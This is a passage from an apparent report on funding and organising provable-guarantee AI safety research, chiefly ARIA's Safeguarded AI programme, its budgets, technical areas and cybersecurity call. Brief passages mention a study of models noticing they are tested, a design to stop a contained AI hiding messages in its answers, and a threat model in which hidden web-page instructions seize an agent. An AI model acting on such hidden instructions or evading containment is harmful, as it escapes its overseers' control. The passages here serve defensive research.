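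Schmidt Sciences is a private version of the same form. Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded it in 2024 to fund several areas of science. Its AI safety programme opened with $10m for 27 projects (Schmidt Sciences, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025) and later added projects on models that reason at length before they answer. For the 2026 round, Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for up to $1m, or for $1m to $5m and sometimes more, over one to three years. It prefers joint proposals from several laboratories, and it can lend them computing power and software engineers.

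The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs traditional academic funding calls. In 2023 it announced $10.9m of awards under its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which Transformer described in 2025 as the largest philanthropic funder in this area. The arrangement let Open Philanthropy use a national system of expert review without building one, and let the NSF move into the subject sooner than its own budget might have allowed.

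### How much of the grant money goes to guarantees

Of these three funds, the NSF programme is the closest match. One of its awards, to the University of Michigan, Arizona State University and Ohio State University, addresses the lack of safety guarantees in systems that learn by trial and error. Another, at the University of Pennsylvania, combines trial-and-error learning with formal methods and a statistical technique called conformal prediction.

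Conformal prediction is an easy way to get a guarantee about a neural network without examining its internals. Suppose engineers record how far a robot strays from its predicted path on 999 trips. If the next trip is drawn from the same conditions, each of the 1,000 trips is equally likely to have the largest error. So the chance that the next trip's error is larger than all the earlier ones is at most 1 in 1,000. This argument no longer holds if the robot moves to a new building, which is the weakness of learning guarantees described in the previous section.

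Schmidt Sciences also funds a little work like this. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists 47 featured projects. Judging by titles alone, two (4%) are plainly about guarantees: a conformal framework for language models and a project on the formal verification of software. A generous count might add three more, including a guardrail based on Bengio's "cautious scientist" idea, bringing the share to 11%. Most of the others concern tests, benchmarks, attacks and the reasoning that models write down. In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences asks for research on forecasting misalignment, measuring and correcting it, and overseeing AI systems that exceed human ability. A proposal based on proofs could fit under the last of these aims, but Schmidt Sciences does not ask for one under any of them.

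The Alignment Project is harder to classify because its announcement does not divide the awards by the type of result they are meant to produce. Two of its advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, favour provable guarantees in their statements on the project's website, which UK AISI runs. Other advisers there stress cognitive science or the study of how serious the risks are.

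The funders and winners have publicly described at least eight of the grants. They promise provable guarantees for only one of the eight. CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research institute and one of the fund's backers, says that project uses game theory to limit misbehaviour among groups of AI agents. Several other projects are mathematical but don't promise a guarantee. For example, a project in Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* will model how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes a project further from provable guarantees, a two-year study of whether models notice they are being tested.

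The eight grants were picked for publicity, so they are a poor sample of the 60. Even so, counting the whole £27m, or all of Schmidt Sciences' spending, as funding for guaranteed safety would be a serious mistake. A programme director who assumes that these funds already cover the subject may leave part of it unfunded.

### How long grants last and who pays for them

Even generous grant funds can be hard to plan around. In February 2026 the Alignment Project promised to open a second round that summer. UK AISI later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A mathematician who had started to move into the field because of the first announcement would have had to find other funding.

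Schmidt Sciences usually pays for a multi-year project through a series of one-year gifts, with later gifts depending on progress (*Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Suppose a project has a 90% chance of renewal at each annual review. A three-year project needs two renewals, so it has an 81% chance of full funding. That is tolerable for one research group writing its own papers. But if three groups are building parts of the same tool and their reviews are independent, the chance that all three get full funding is 0.81³, or 53%.

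Annual gifts also have advantages. A gift needs only a simple letter, whereas a grant needs a signed contract with clauses on matters such as intellectual property. The terms can also change as the science does. Schmidt Sciences will pay some of the money early in places such as France, where the law may require a university to hold several years of funding before it hires a postdoctoral researcher. It also limits overheads to 10% of an award, so nearly all the money goes to research, but this may deter universities whose real overheads are higher.

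Taking money from AI companies may also weaken a fund's independence. OpenAI supplies £5.6m of the Alignment Project's £27m, about a fifth, for research into risks that its own products may pose. The institute runs the selection and uses outside reviewers, so OpenAI does not choose the recipients on its own. Even so, a fund would be in a stronger position to declare a leading company's approach impossible to certify if it did not take that company's money.

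The same people also hold several roles. Yoshua Bengio advises the Alignment Project and founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of its grants. Zico Kolter, another adviser, won funding in Schmidt Sciences' first round while on OpenAI's board. Such overlap is hard to avoid in so small a field and is not evidence of unfair decisions. But when three funders back the same idea, an evaluator should not assume that three independent groups of experts have approved it.

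### Small nonprofits built around a founder

Some people would rather do the work, or start new organisations to do it, than hand out grants. Atlas Computing began in October 2023 with nearly $1m, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, and Protocol Labs, a technology company. It had no office, and its only two staff were Evan Miyazono, the chief executive, and Daniel Windham, who led its software work. Miyazono had worked closely with Dalrymple at Protocol Labs.

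Miyazono and Windham chose to make Atlas Computing a nonprofit so that anyone who followed good safety practice could use its results. It wanted to build useful products from the ideas behind Safeguarded AI and find people to use them, without waiting for ARIA's research or taking ARIA's money. It planned a tool to help people turn old code or plain English into a formal specification, from which AI would produce a program and a proof. It also planned a contest in predicting which substances are toxic, modelled on one for predicting the shapes of proteins. Miyazono and Windham hoped the contest would show that a formal specification language could describe something in biology.

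The first plan attracted a grant for a tool to write, review and check specifications of computer code, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono*. But by August 2025 Atlas Computing had changed its strategy to listing the most important neglected problems caused by powerful AI, working out what skills each one needed, and helping specialists start on them. Miyazono had also become a research fellow at Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up larger scientific projects, and moved much of the formal verification work there.

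Atlas Computing took time to staff its new strategy. In November, Miyazono hoped to hire a small group in December or January (*Atlas Computing updates*, 2025). In February, Miyazono was still recruiting and raising money, and hoped the group would start later that quarter (*Atlas Computing updates*, 2026). By then Atlas had published a broad list of challenges and a second list of about 20 in cybersecurity.

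Atlas Computing's 2026 method starts with a problem and looks for a founder later. *Field Strategist*, its advertisement for three to seven jobs, explains the steps. A strategist first describes how advances in AI create a particular risk and what an organisation could do about it. Leading experts must then confirm that the solution is plausible, and the officials or managers whose behaviour it is meant to change must confirm that it would do so. Once the strategist has identified likely funders and the experience a founder needs, a recruiter helps find someone to lead the organisation. Atlas prefers an experienced professional to the young, risk-seeking generalists whom investors favour.

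The step involving decision-makers is worth copying. It is easy to write a good specification language that no regulator or engineer asked for, and asking them beforehand takes little effort. Their stated intentions are weaker evidence than their behaviour, but better than a funder's guess.

Money is the obvious obstacle. At the advertised salaries of about $140,000 to $200,000, three to seven strategists would cost between $420,000 and $1.4m a year before benefits. Atlas started with less than $1.4m. The work has also moved well beyond guarantees, to biosecurity and to protecting people's ability to tell what is true. Some interest in guarantees remains. A researcher at Atlas is technical lead of CSLib, a project to put undergraduate computer science into Lean, and has started to formalise a library that Amazon's cloud business uses for arithmetic on very large numbers.

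A small nonprofit can change direction within months, without permission from a minister or a university. But people who relied on its old direction lack the protection that needing such permission would give them, and a founder who leaves may take a project along.

The Beneficial AI Foundation has stayed closer to one idea, replacing neural networks with verified code. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who proposed this with Omohundro, works on it with the foundation. It has advertised for specialists in formal verification to work remotely or near MIT. It also gave about $360,000 to two recipients in 2024 and accepted no unsolicited proposals, according to an AI-written summary on Impala, a fundraising database. The figure needs checking against the foundation's tax filings.

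*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) describes "vericoding", in which a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. In tests, AI succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The Lean figure is surely out of date after the AI-written proofs of 2026. The foundation was also building open-source tools for this work and verifying the messaging app Signal.

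A founder with a strong conviction can develop one idea into a product that people use, which grant holders rarely have time to do. But such an organisation may have nobody in a position to say that the idea is wrong. Tegmark conjectures that smarter networks will be able to turn more of their knowledge into ordinary code. If that conjecture is false, a fund with 60 projects could continue with its other projects, but this foundation would lose much of its case.

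### Focused research organisations

A focused research organisation, or FRO, is a nonprofit that hires a full-time team for a limited period, often about five years, to produce one tool or dataset for everyone to use. Like a start-up, it has a chief executive and deadlines. Its founders choose a problem that holds back many other researchers, write a plan with milestones, and raise enough money to cover most or all of the work. At the end they close the organisation or pass its product to someone who will maintain it.

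Lean's developers work this way. Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich started the Lean FRO in 2023, with a five-year plan to improve the language and make it self-sustaining. It illustrates why the form exists. Professors cannot easily publish papers about faster compilers or clearer error messages, students who write software leave when they graduate, and companies have little incentive to pay for shared tools, as the first section described. Mathematicians could rely on the proofs described in that section only because someone had done this work.

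Miyazono, the founder of Atlas Computing, came to the same conclusion from experience, writing that formal verification and methods for governing AI hardware both made more sense at the scale of a focused research organisation (FRO). Convergent Research, which pioneered the model, has helped to build nine FROs.

ARIA pays Convergent to bring the focused research organisation (FRO) model to Britain. Its call for new British FROs attracted more than 90 proposals within weeks, and its staff then helped teams turn their research goals into fundable plans. ARIA says it has chosen two of the teams for core funding, but one will work on brain interfaces and the other on ecosystems. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme still builds its toolkit through contracts with separate teams.

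An FRO needs a target that somebody can describe before the work starts, such as a proof checker, a specification editor or a library of definitions for hospital equipment. A general theory of harm is unsuitable because it depends on what people ought to value, which five years of funded work towards milestones cannot settle. The fixed term forces the team to finish something, but users may still depend on the tool after the staff have gone. Before the final year begins, funders should settle who will maintain it.

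### Conveners on small budgets

The cheapest form of organisation only brings people together. The Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, for example, have run since April 2024 under Horizon Omega, a small Canadian nonprofit. Its founder, Orpheus Lummis, organises them. *Speaker recommendations for the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars* (Lummis, 2025) explains that they are usually monthly and last an hour, half of it for discussion. Typically 15 to 25 people attend live, and 80 to 200 watch the recording within three months.

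The series received $6,000 for six months of 2024. According to Manifund's *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2026*, it had raised nothing in the 12 months before Lummis asked for support for 2026. Lummis offered to continue irregularly without funding, to guarantee monthly seminars for $10,000, or to add social events, a debate, a website and a part-time second organiser for $30,000. The series was still running in May 2026, when Lummis invited people to a talk on formal guarantees for the most advanced AI (Lummis, 2026, *GSAI Seminar May 2026*).

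This form produces the most contact between researchers for the money, but it is also the most fragile. The request to Manifund lists the organiser's limited time as a risk and includes a backup organiser only in its largest budget.

A convener can become steadier by doing several things at once. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI* page lists small grants, workshops, online seminars, one-year fellowships and a $10,000 prize for security that is easy to use. It also includes a map of possible technical routes to secure AI, so newcomers can see where a project might fit. Because the institute covers far more than guarantees, a specialist may find fewer close colleagues there than at one of Lummis's seminars.

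### The forms side by side

The money figures below measure different things, such as annual spending, total awards and a founding budget, so they indicate only rough scale.

| Form and case | Began | Money | People | Does well | Does badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State research agency: ARIA | 2023 | £152.3m spent in 2025–26; £59m budget for Safeguarded AI | 86 staff | Runs large programmes and can redirect them | Starts slowly; depends on each director |
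| Government-led coalition: Alignment Project | 2025 | £27m | Over 100 technical staff recruited by the host institute | Reaches many countries and disciplines quickly | Offers no sure second round; takes money from AI companies |
| Philanthropic science fund: Schmidt Sciences | 2024; AI safety programme 2025 | $10m in first round; later grants may exceed $5m | Own staff and outside reviewers | Pays for ambitious work with little paperwork | Decides on later years annually; depends on one family |
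| Science-agency programme: NSF | First awards 2023 | $10.9m | University teams | Supports theory and trains researchers | Leaves projects separate |
| Small nonprofit: Atlas Computing | 2023 | Nearly $1m at the start | 2 at the start | Finds gaps and changes direction freely | Struggles to raise money and hire |
| Research foundation: Beneficial AI Foundation | By 2024 | About $360,000 in grants in 2024 | Tegmark and colleagues | Takes one idea through to a product | Depends on one person's judgement |
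| Focused research organisation: Lean FRO | 2023 | Several years' funding raised early | Full-time engineers | Finishes a difficult public tool | Needs a clear target and a later maintainer |
| Convener: Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars | 2024 | $6,000 for six months of 2024 | 1 organiser | Connects researchers very cheaply | May stop if the organiser does |

### Matching the form to the work

Open calls are best suited to theory. Nobody knows in advance which mathematician will find a better bound, so it makes sense to support many people and expect most of them to fail. Each result can also stand alone, so cancelling one grant does little damage to the others. Awards should last at least as long as a doctorate or a postdoctoral post. An ordinary multi-year academic grant is therefore better than a larger one-year gift, unless the funder commits at the start to funding later years.

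Tools need a different arrangement because their parts have to work together. An FRO is the natural choice once people agree on what to build. Before that, a director with a large budget can pay several teams to try rival designs and then drop the weaker ones. Safeguarded AI is still at this earlier stage. Its toolkit will need an owner once the programme's work ends in 2027, and a new FRO would be a sensible choice, better than a collection of unrelated grants.

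An organisation that wants its work deployed must be able to work with companies. ARIA gave 21% of its 2025–26 research awards, by value, to firms, whereas Schmidt Sciences lets firms join a project but not lead it. HASH, a start-up in the programme that Dalrymple founded, interviewed over 80 people in the drug supply business while looking for useful applications. A state agency can pay for that kind of preparation and talk to regulators. A small foundation can manage deployment when it picks a single well-known product, as Tegmark's has with Signal. None of these organisations can make a hospital or a grid operator adopt a verified system, so they need a willing customer well before the proof is ready.

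Community-building costs so little that it rarely needs its own organisation. The fullest version of the seminar series would cost $30,000 a year, far less than employing one of the strategists Atlas wants to hire. A large programme could fund it with a tiny share of its budget, provided that the organiser could also invite the programme's critics. The money should go first towards a second organiser.

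## Dividing the programme into parts, stages and budgets

ARIA had a director, a settled aim and £59m, but it could not just invite bids to make AI provably safe. No team has all the skills, and separate teams left to themselves would probably build parts that don't fit together. The director therefore has to divide the goal into jobs that teams can finish, and decide what each team must hand to the others. Safeguarded AI has been divided in this way twice, and some of the same numbers refer to different things in each division.

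### The 2024 and 2026 divisions

The 2024 plan had three Technical Areas (TAs), which followed the steps of the gatekeeper design. In the first, which ARIA called scaffolding, teams would build a language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. In the second, machine-learning researchers would use frontier AI to help experts write the world models, and would train controllers simple enough to verify. In the third, applications teams would try the results on real problems, such as balancing an electricity grid.

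Ammann's 2026 thesis has only two areas, tooling and applications. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA says it dropped machine learning because general AI models had improved faster than it expected.

| Work | 2024 number | 2026 number | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common modelling language and proof certificates | TA1.1 | TA1.1, Theory | Fewer teams work on the main product |
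| Storing and checking models and proofs | TA1.2 | TA1.2, Infrastructure | AI agents are now the main intended users |
| Tools for people | TA1.3 | TA1.3, Interaction Paradigms | Auditing the work of many agents matters more |
| Social questions | TA2 at first, TA1.4 from August | TA1.4, Socio-Technical Integration | Little change since the move |
| Machine learning | TA2 | None | ARIA cancelled it |
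| Applications | TA3 | TA2 | Cybersecurity comes first |

"TA2" therefore means machine learning in a document from early 2025 and applications in one from mid-2026.

In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), Dalrymple moved the work on social questions next to the theory area, partly because of the type of contract it needed. The machine-learning area was to be a single large effort, but for social questions he planned to fund several academic groups that would publish openly, as in the theory area.

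Cancelling the machine learning part left no one clearly responsible for research on AI that learns world models. HASH, the start-up that now leads the interaction area, still considers this research important and is continuing its own. The programme is relying on general-purpose AI to do the job well enough.

### A common language for models and proofs

Engineers might describe a power line with differential equations, a queue with a table of probabilities and a factory with a diagram. The theory teams have to define a language that can express all of these and combine them. Ten modelling languages would need 45 two-way translators, one for each pair, but only ten if each can be translated to and from a common language.

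Petri nets are one example of what the language has to cover. They are diagrams with "places" that hold tokens and "transitions" that move them. Suppose a depot and a hospital share four gas cylinders, each represented by a token. The transition "deliver" removes a token from the depot and adds one to the hospital, and "return" does the opposite. Neither changes the total, so there are always four cylinders.

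A programme notebook hosted by Ink & Switch, a software research group that ARIA funds, builds up to a richer version of the Petri net, the stochastic dynamic coloured Petri net. In this version, tokens can carry data that change over time, such as the pressure in a cylinder, and events can happen at random. The notebook has examples from an industrial gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory.

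Ammann is betting on category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things connect and combine. In category theory, Petri nets, circuits and program structure can all be represented as diagrams of objects joined by rules. The language should also handle continuous quantities, chance and Knightian uncertainty, without assuming that a system has a finite number of states.

Joining models is useful only if their proofs can be joined too. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part's proof assumes that the others stay within stated limits. Suppose a generator keeps the grid's frequency within limits for the next second if demand has stayed within limits so far, and a battery controller keeps demand within limits for the next second if frequency has. If frequency and demand both start within limits, neither can be the first to go outside them, so both stay there. If each part has 1,000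 states, a checker might examine 2,000 states instead of a million combinations.

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple describes the world model as a tool for proving statements, such as a limit on the chance of three hurricanes at once, rather than as a simulator. A neural network could still help, for example by proposing a solution to a differential equation, and a checker would then measure how far that solution is from satisfying the equation.

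Dalrymple calls that check very easy, but passing it does not always guarantee a small error. Suppose a proposed curve starts at the right value and its slope departs from the equation by at most *r*. For the equation *x*′ = −*x*, the curve is never wrong by more than *r*. For *x*′ = *x*, the error can grow to *r*(e^*t* − 1), which is about 22,000 times *r* when *t* is 10. The method works much better for systems that damp small errors than for systems that amplify them.

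According to ARIA's list of 22 theory projects, the theory area's main product will be one dissertation-length definition of the language, which the other areas will use. The mathematician John Baez reported in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) that the director had released most of the teams from the main effort by November 2025. A smaller group was to write about 300 pages by September 2026.

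Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this work to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the basis of the database language SQL. The first commercial SQL database appeared nine years later, in 1979. Safeguarded AI allowed about 15 months between the dissertation and the end of the programme, although some coding had already begun.

### A proof database for many AI agents

AI agents that work in parallel can easily invalidate each other's proofs. For example, one agent might lower the safe level in a tank's specification from 90 litres to 80 while another proves a controller safe for 90. Git, the usual tool for combining programmers' changes, compares text, so it reports no conflict if the edits are in different files. The mistake appears only when somebody rechecks the proof.

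The infrastructure teams aim to prevent this by making saving and proof-checking the same operation. The database would refuse to combine the two changes and would show which requirement they break. It would recheck only the results that depend on the new level. Each agent would work on its own copy, so it would not have to wait for a central server.

Dalrymple expects the programme to use Kolm, a new database that is also a proof assistant (software for writing and checking proofs). Kolm is decentralised and checks proofs piece by piece as many contributors build them. Dalrymple expects most future gains to come from huge numbers of AI agents working together, rather than from making a single agent cleverer. At the time of the interview, Kolm's code was on GitHub but at a very early stage.

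Under the plan, people could call Kolm while writing a Lean proof, and Kolm would accept results that Lean has checked. Kolm could then draw on years of work in Lean, but anyone who relied on an imported result would have to trust Lean's checker as well as Kolm's.

Slow checking could leave most of a large fleet of AI agents idle. A checker that takes six seconds per result handles 10 results a minute. If an agent needs 10 minutes to write each result, the checker can keep only about 100 agents busy, so about 900 agents in a fleet of 1,000 would be waiting. Ammann therefore wants many checks to run in parallel, close to the AI models that write the proofs.

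An outside project had the same problem. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used many AI agents to verify xv6, an operating-system kernel. Each agent had its own copy of a Git repository, and the proof reached 1.6 million lines of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The researchers closely tracked how long proofs took to check, because slow ones delayed everything that came later.

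This supports Ammann's diagnosis, but it also shows how much ordinary tools can do. The Riemann proof was larger still, at 17 million lines of Lean. Kolm will have to improve on the current versions of Git, Rocq and Lean, which all have a long head start. ARIA may not need to build everything itself. HASH says its data tools closely match Ammann's wish list, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

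### Tools for writing and auditing specifications

As agents write longer proofs, more depends on the few statements that people still have to read. *Prove2Me* (2026) points out that AI can write an empty statement and still prove it. For example, "whenever the tank is both below 80 litres and above 90, the valve shuts" is true of every tank because the condition can never be met.

*Prove2Me*, a platform for turning mathematics into formal proofs, deals with this by fixing in advance what people must review: the goal, the definitions it depends on and a few milestone results. Agents can add any other theorems they need. At 500 lines an hour, reading the xv6 proof would take 3,200 hours, while reading a core of 1,000 lines would take two.

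The xv6 researchers also avoid relying on most of the specifications for individual functions. If two of these conflict, Rocq rejects the final theorem about the whole kernel. However, this check can't show that the final theorem is what people wanted.

The interaction teams are supposed to make such reviews easier. Ammann wants tools that help experts turn informal aims into specifications, uncover unstated assumptions, and find surprising cases that a draft allows. The tools should also show where each change came from and, once a system is running, warn its operators when observations no longer fit the model.

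Ink & Switch is building GAIOS, a shared workspace for people and language models, to study how they can work together on safety-critical tasks. Such a workspace needs to control who can connect and which documents they can request. *Introducing GAIOS* describes Keyhive, the access system Ink & Switch is developing for this purpose.

Some specifications will be hard to write even with good tools. Dalrymple would stop a contained AI from hiding messages in its answer by adding about 50 ranked tiebreakers, such as a preference for the smoothest design, until only one answer was possible. Dalrymple guesses, without giving a calculation, that tasks suited to this treatment produce 5 to 12% of GDP. If so, an AI restricted to unique answers could do a lot of valuable work.

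### Deciding whose risk tolerance counts

The sociotechnical teams study how the people affected might decide what a risk limit should be, a question that better tools for writing the limit do not settle. Ammann is interested in public deliberation and in bargaining formulas, the best known of which is John Nash's.

Suppose residents and customers have to agree on a risk limit for a gas plant. They score each option by how much better it is for them than no agreement:

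| Limit | Residents | Customers | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Medium | 4 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| Strict | 7 | 2 | 9 | 14 |

Adding the scores favours the loose limit, which gives residents almost nothing. Multiplying them, as in Nash's method, favours the medium limit. That result stays the same if customers double all their scores, so neither group gains by scaling up its numbers. But the formula doesn't determine who counts as a resident, or what should happen if the two groups fail to agree.

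The teams also study how a proof can be used outside the organisation that produced it. A regulator may need to check a certificate without seeing a company's secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might make this possible. Ammann asks which institutions could hold the users of these tools to account and share the benefits widely.

### How delays spread

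Delays in the theory work disrupt the programme most. Programmers can build storage and access controls before the specification language is fully defined, but they can't finish a checker while the meaning of the language is still changing, so the interaction tools have nothing stable to display. Those tools also need fast infrastructure, because engineers in a meeting won't wait an hour to find out whether a draft specification allows an accident.

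Sociotechnical work is easy to neglect because the code would still run if that work were late. But the first deployment would then use a risk limit that engineers had chosen by themselves.

Theorists and toolmakers, in turn, need real examples early to avoid solving the wrong problem. In the 2024 revision, Dalrymple therefore moved the first applications call from last to second, directly after theory. Nine applications teams were taking part by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

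The newer cybersecurity projects depend much less on the toolkit. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA's essay about the call, encourages teams to use any AI and tools they can get. That is sensible for projects that start before Kolm is ready, but all these projects could succeed without anyone testing the common language.

ARIA should therefore make sure at least one serious application uses the new toolkit before the programme ends. HASH's pilots in chemical and drug supply chains are good candidates because HASH is already working with industrial partners on them.

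### The published budget

Only some parts of the programme have a published funding figure that can be traced. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the 2025 call, *ARIA: Safeguarded AI: Technical Areas 1.2 + 1.3*, gives the figures for infrastructure and interaction. Its *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity* (2026) gives those for later cybersecurity awards. ARIA's main programme page gives the £59m total and the £22m for eight cybersecurity projects. Ammann's thesis gives the £18m originally intended for machine learning, and *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* gives the £20m cybersecurity offer.

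| Part | Amount | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | £59m | Total budget |
| Theory | Not found | 22 projects |
| Infrastructure and interaction | £14.2m | ARIA expected to fund 3 to 6 teams |
| Sociotechnical integration | Not found | Several teams |
| Machine learning (TA2 in 2024) | £18m reserved | Moved to tooling; split between its parts not found |
| First applications projects (TA3 in 2024) | Not found | Nine teams |
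| Cybersecurity call (TA2 in 2026) | £20m offered, £22m awarded | Eight projects, averaging £2.75m |
| Later cybersecurity awards | £2.5m to £3.5m per team | Total not found |
| Opportunity seeds | Up to £500,000 each | 15 small grants outside the programme |

Subtracting the known amounts from £59m does not give a reliable figure for the rest of the programme. The known amounts mix reserves, offers and awards from different years, some may overlap, and the £59m may not cover exactly the same items. Infrastructure and interaction, the former machine-learning money and the cybersecurity awards add up to £54.2m, so the subtraction would leave £4.8m for theory, the social questions, the first nine applications teams and any later awards.

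The figures show a large shift towards tooling. In May 2026 Ammann said that tooling was fully funded and that some money for applications was still unallocated. A director with further ideas for the toolkit would have had to move money from elsewhere.

A small team can also win an award and still lack cash when it needs it. Ink & Switch has 30 months of work in the programme, yet it sought extra working capital through Manifund, a funding website. In a comment on Ink & Switch's *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, Austin Chen of Manifund describes the money as an interest-free loan due after 24 months. The repayment would double if a company bought Ink & Switch.

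### Stages, seeds and a fixed end

A stage gate is a point at which a funder decides whether to continue before committing more money. ARIA planned one for its machine learning area, where it would pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, then give £18m to one nonprofit, according to ARIA's archive of calls. When ARIA cancelled the area, the £18m was still available for other work.

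If the proposal stage had cost £1m, it would have been worth it, ignoring the delay, if it gave ARIA more than a 1 in 18 chance of avoiding a wasted £18m. Gates are therefore good value before large awards, but less so before small ones, where writing and judging proposals can cost a large share of the grant.

The first applications projects were also a stage, with another call meant to follow. When ARIA dropped that call, it considered extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress. It now reviews new cybersecurity proposals every quarter and can decide to fund none of them.

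The opportunity seeds are a cheaper way to explore. ARIA lists 15, worth at most £7.5m together. They fund research on mathematics for safe AI, but the programme does not have to depend on the results. One team is building a set of test problems for software verification, and another is studying whether language models can write large logical expert systems. Metaculus, a forecasting organisation, has a seed for work on calculating risks.

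Some seeds support rival routes to a guarantee. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theory project in the main programme has closed, but Kosoy also has a seed for a wider learning-theory agenda. Daniel Murfet has one for work on singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn. If proofs about AI products turn out to be less useful than Ammann hopes, these researchers will already have been working on alternatives.

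Seeds can also help with recruitment, because a small grant lets a funder see how somebody works before trusting them with more. Agustín Martínez Suñé had a seed at Oxford for planning tests and reinforcement learning, and is now the programme's Science and Technology Lead.

The programme is due to end in late 2027, at the early end of its founder's estimate. In 2022 Dalrymple expected the original agenda to take five to ten years, finishing between 2027 and 2032. He recalls that Connor Leahy, another AI safety researcher, thought 30 to 60 years more likely. Dalrymple now expects only some useful tools by the end of 2027. Ink & Switch thinks the programme will probably miss some of its goals, but expects to leave behind open-source parts that others can use.

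A fixed end date forces teams to release something, but it leaves little time to learn from users. Ammann is considering another applications call in 2027, and projects funded through it would have less than a year unless ARIA extended the programme. The tooling is open-source or freely licensed by default, so others may continue the work, though Ammann still has to decide who will maintain the tooling.

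### Designed programmes and open funds

The Alignment Project, described in the previous section, is an open fund with a broad agenda, and its 60 projects do not have to fit together. If each project had an independent 1 in 20 chance of producing a major result, the fund would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one.

Such a fund would get three major results on average, but they would rarely form a toolkit. One might be a proof about neural networks in Lean, another a method for public deliberation, and the third a model of the climate in its own notation. No grant holder would have a reason to spend two years connecting them. ARIA's director can require a common language, issue funding calls in a useful order and move £18m when one part no longer seems necessary.

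The drawback of that control is that a single mistake can affect the whole programme. If category theory proves to be a poor basis for the common language, the database and the interfaces will be worse too, however good their programmers are. Teams that depend on the director's plan will also find it hard to criticise. Projects in an open fund are more independent, though reviewers with the same tastes can still choose 60 versions of the same idea.

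ARIA's theory area combined the two approaches by starting with many teams and rival formalisms, then narrowing to a small group that would write one definition. That order is fair only if applicants know from the start that most of them will not build the final version. Some money should stay outside the plan throughout, as with the seeds, and someone other than the programme's director should decide how to spend it.

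## Selecting and contracting the research teams

ARIA's cybersecurity call of 20 May 2026 is the most detailed account of how Safeguarded AI selects and contracts research teams. ARIA wanted several "blue teams", each to build security-critical software and prove it secure, and one independent "red team" to attack the results. It planned to start the projects 15 weeks after opening the call.

### A proposal in five pages

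In its call, ARIA gave blue teams five pages to name a first component to secure, the attacker it should withstand, the exact properties they would prove, and everything users would still have to take on trust. Teams also had to say whether the proof would cover the source code or the compiled program, because a compiler can introduce faults that are not in the source.

ARIA expected precise targets, as one of its examples shows. The component is a runtime for AI agents, the software layer through which an agent reaches files, tools and networks. It gives each agent a set of unforgeable tokens, one for each thing the agent may use. The threat model assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, perhaps through instructions hidden in a web page. The team would prove that an agent cannot open a file without the token for it, and that any helper agent it starts has only the tokens passed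 to it. This claim is clear but limited, because an agent that holds the token for a payroll file could still ruin the payroll.

Applicants used the rest of the proposal to outline later targets and describe the team's members and use of AI. ARIA planned to agree a new target with each team every eight weeks, so a detailed 15-month plan would soon have been out of date. It ruled out projects that would only build tools and prototypes with no route to real use. It also warned that proposals would probably fail unless AI was central to them.

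### Six criteria and one decision

ARIA judged blue teams on six criteria:

- Worth shooting for: a proof would close off a whole class of attack at a point on which many other systems depend.
- Well defined: the specification, the threat model and the remaining assumptions are precise, and the costs are realistic.
- Differentiated: AI makes possible a proof that people could not manage alone.
- Responsible: the team has plans for ethical and legal risks, and is honest about the limits of its claims.
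- Motivation and team strength: the members know security, formal methods and AI, and can change target quickly.
- Benefit to the UK: usually, most of the work takes place there.

ARIA publishes no weights for its criteria and expects good proposals to "spike", meaning they excel on some criteria and are weaker on others. Suppose one proposal scores 7 out of 10 on all six criteria, for a total of 42, while another scores 10, 10, 10, 4, 4 and 3, for 41. A panel that adds up the scores will fund the first. A director who already has several steady teams might prefer the second, unless its 3 is for responsibility, which ought to rule out any proposal.

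Staff first screen out proposals that break the format rules or fall outside the call. They also check identities, conflicts of interest and national security risks. Technical experts from inside and outside ARIA then assess the proposals independently. Ammann, the Programme Director, uses their assessments to choose a set of projects that work well together, and must justify the choice within ARIA. For example, if the three best proposals all aim to secure the same kind of server, Ammann may choose a weaker proposal on a different problem over the second and third.

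Anyone with a conflict of interest must stay out of decisions about the applicant concerned. In a field this small, that rule can exclude some of the few people who fully understand a proposal.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 May | Call opens |
| 1 July | Deadline for proposals |
| 3–22 July | Review, with possible meetings for shortlisted teams at the end |
| 31 July | Applicants learn the result |
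| 3–4 August | Ammann holds a first call with each lead researcher |
| By 28 August | Both sides sign |
| 1 September | Work starts |

In August, the two sides could negotiate the activities, milestones and budget, but not ARIA's standard terms. Keeping those terms fixed helps to make a four-week signing period possible. According to the same call, however, ARIA usually aims to sign within six weeks, which would have run to 11 September, after work was due to start. A start-up whose founder can sign for it has an advantage over a university when signing has to be quick.

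### The terms and the reasons for them

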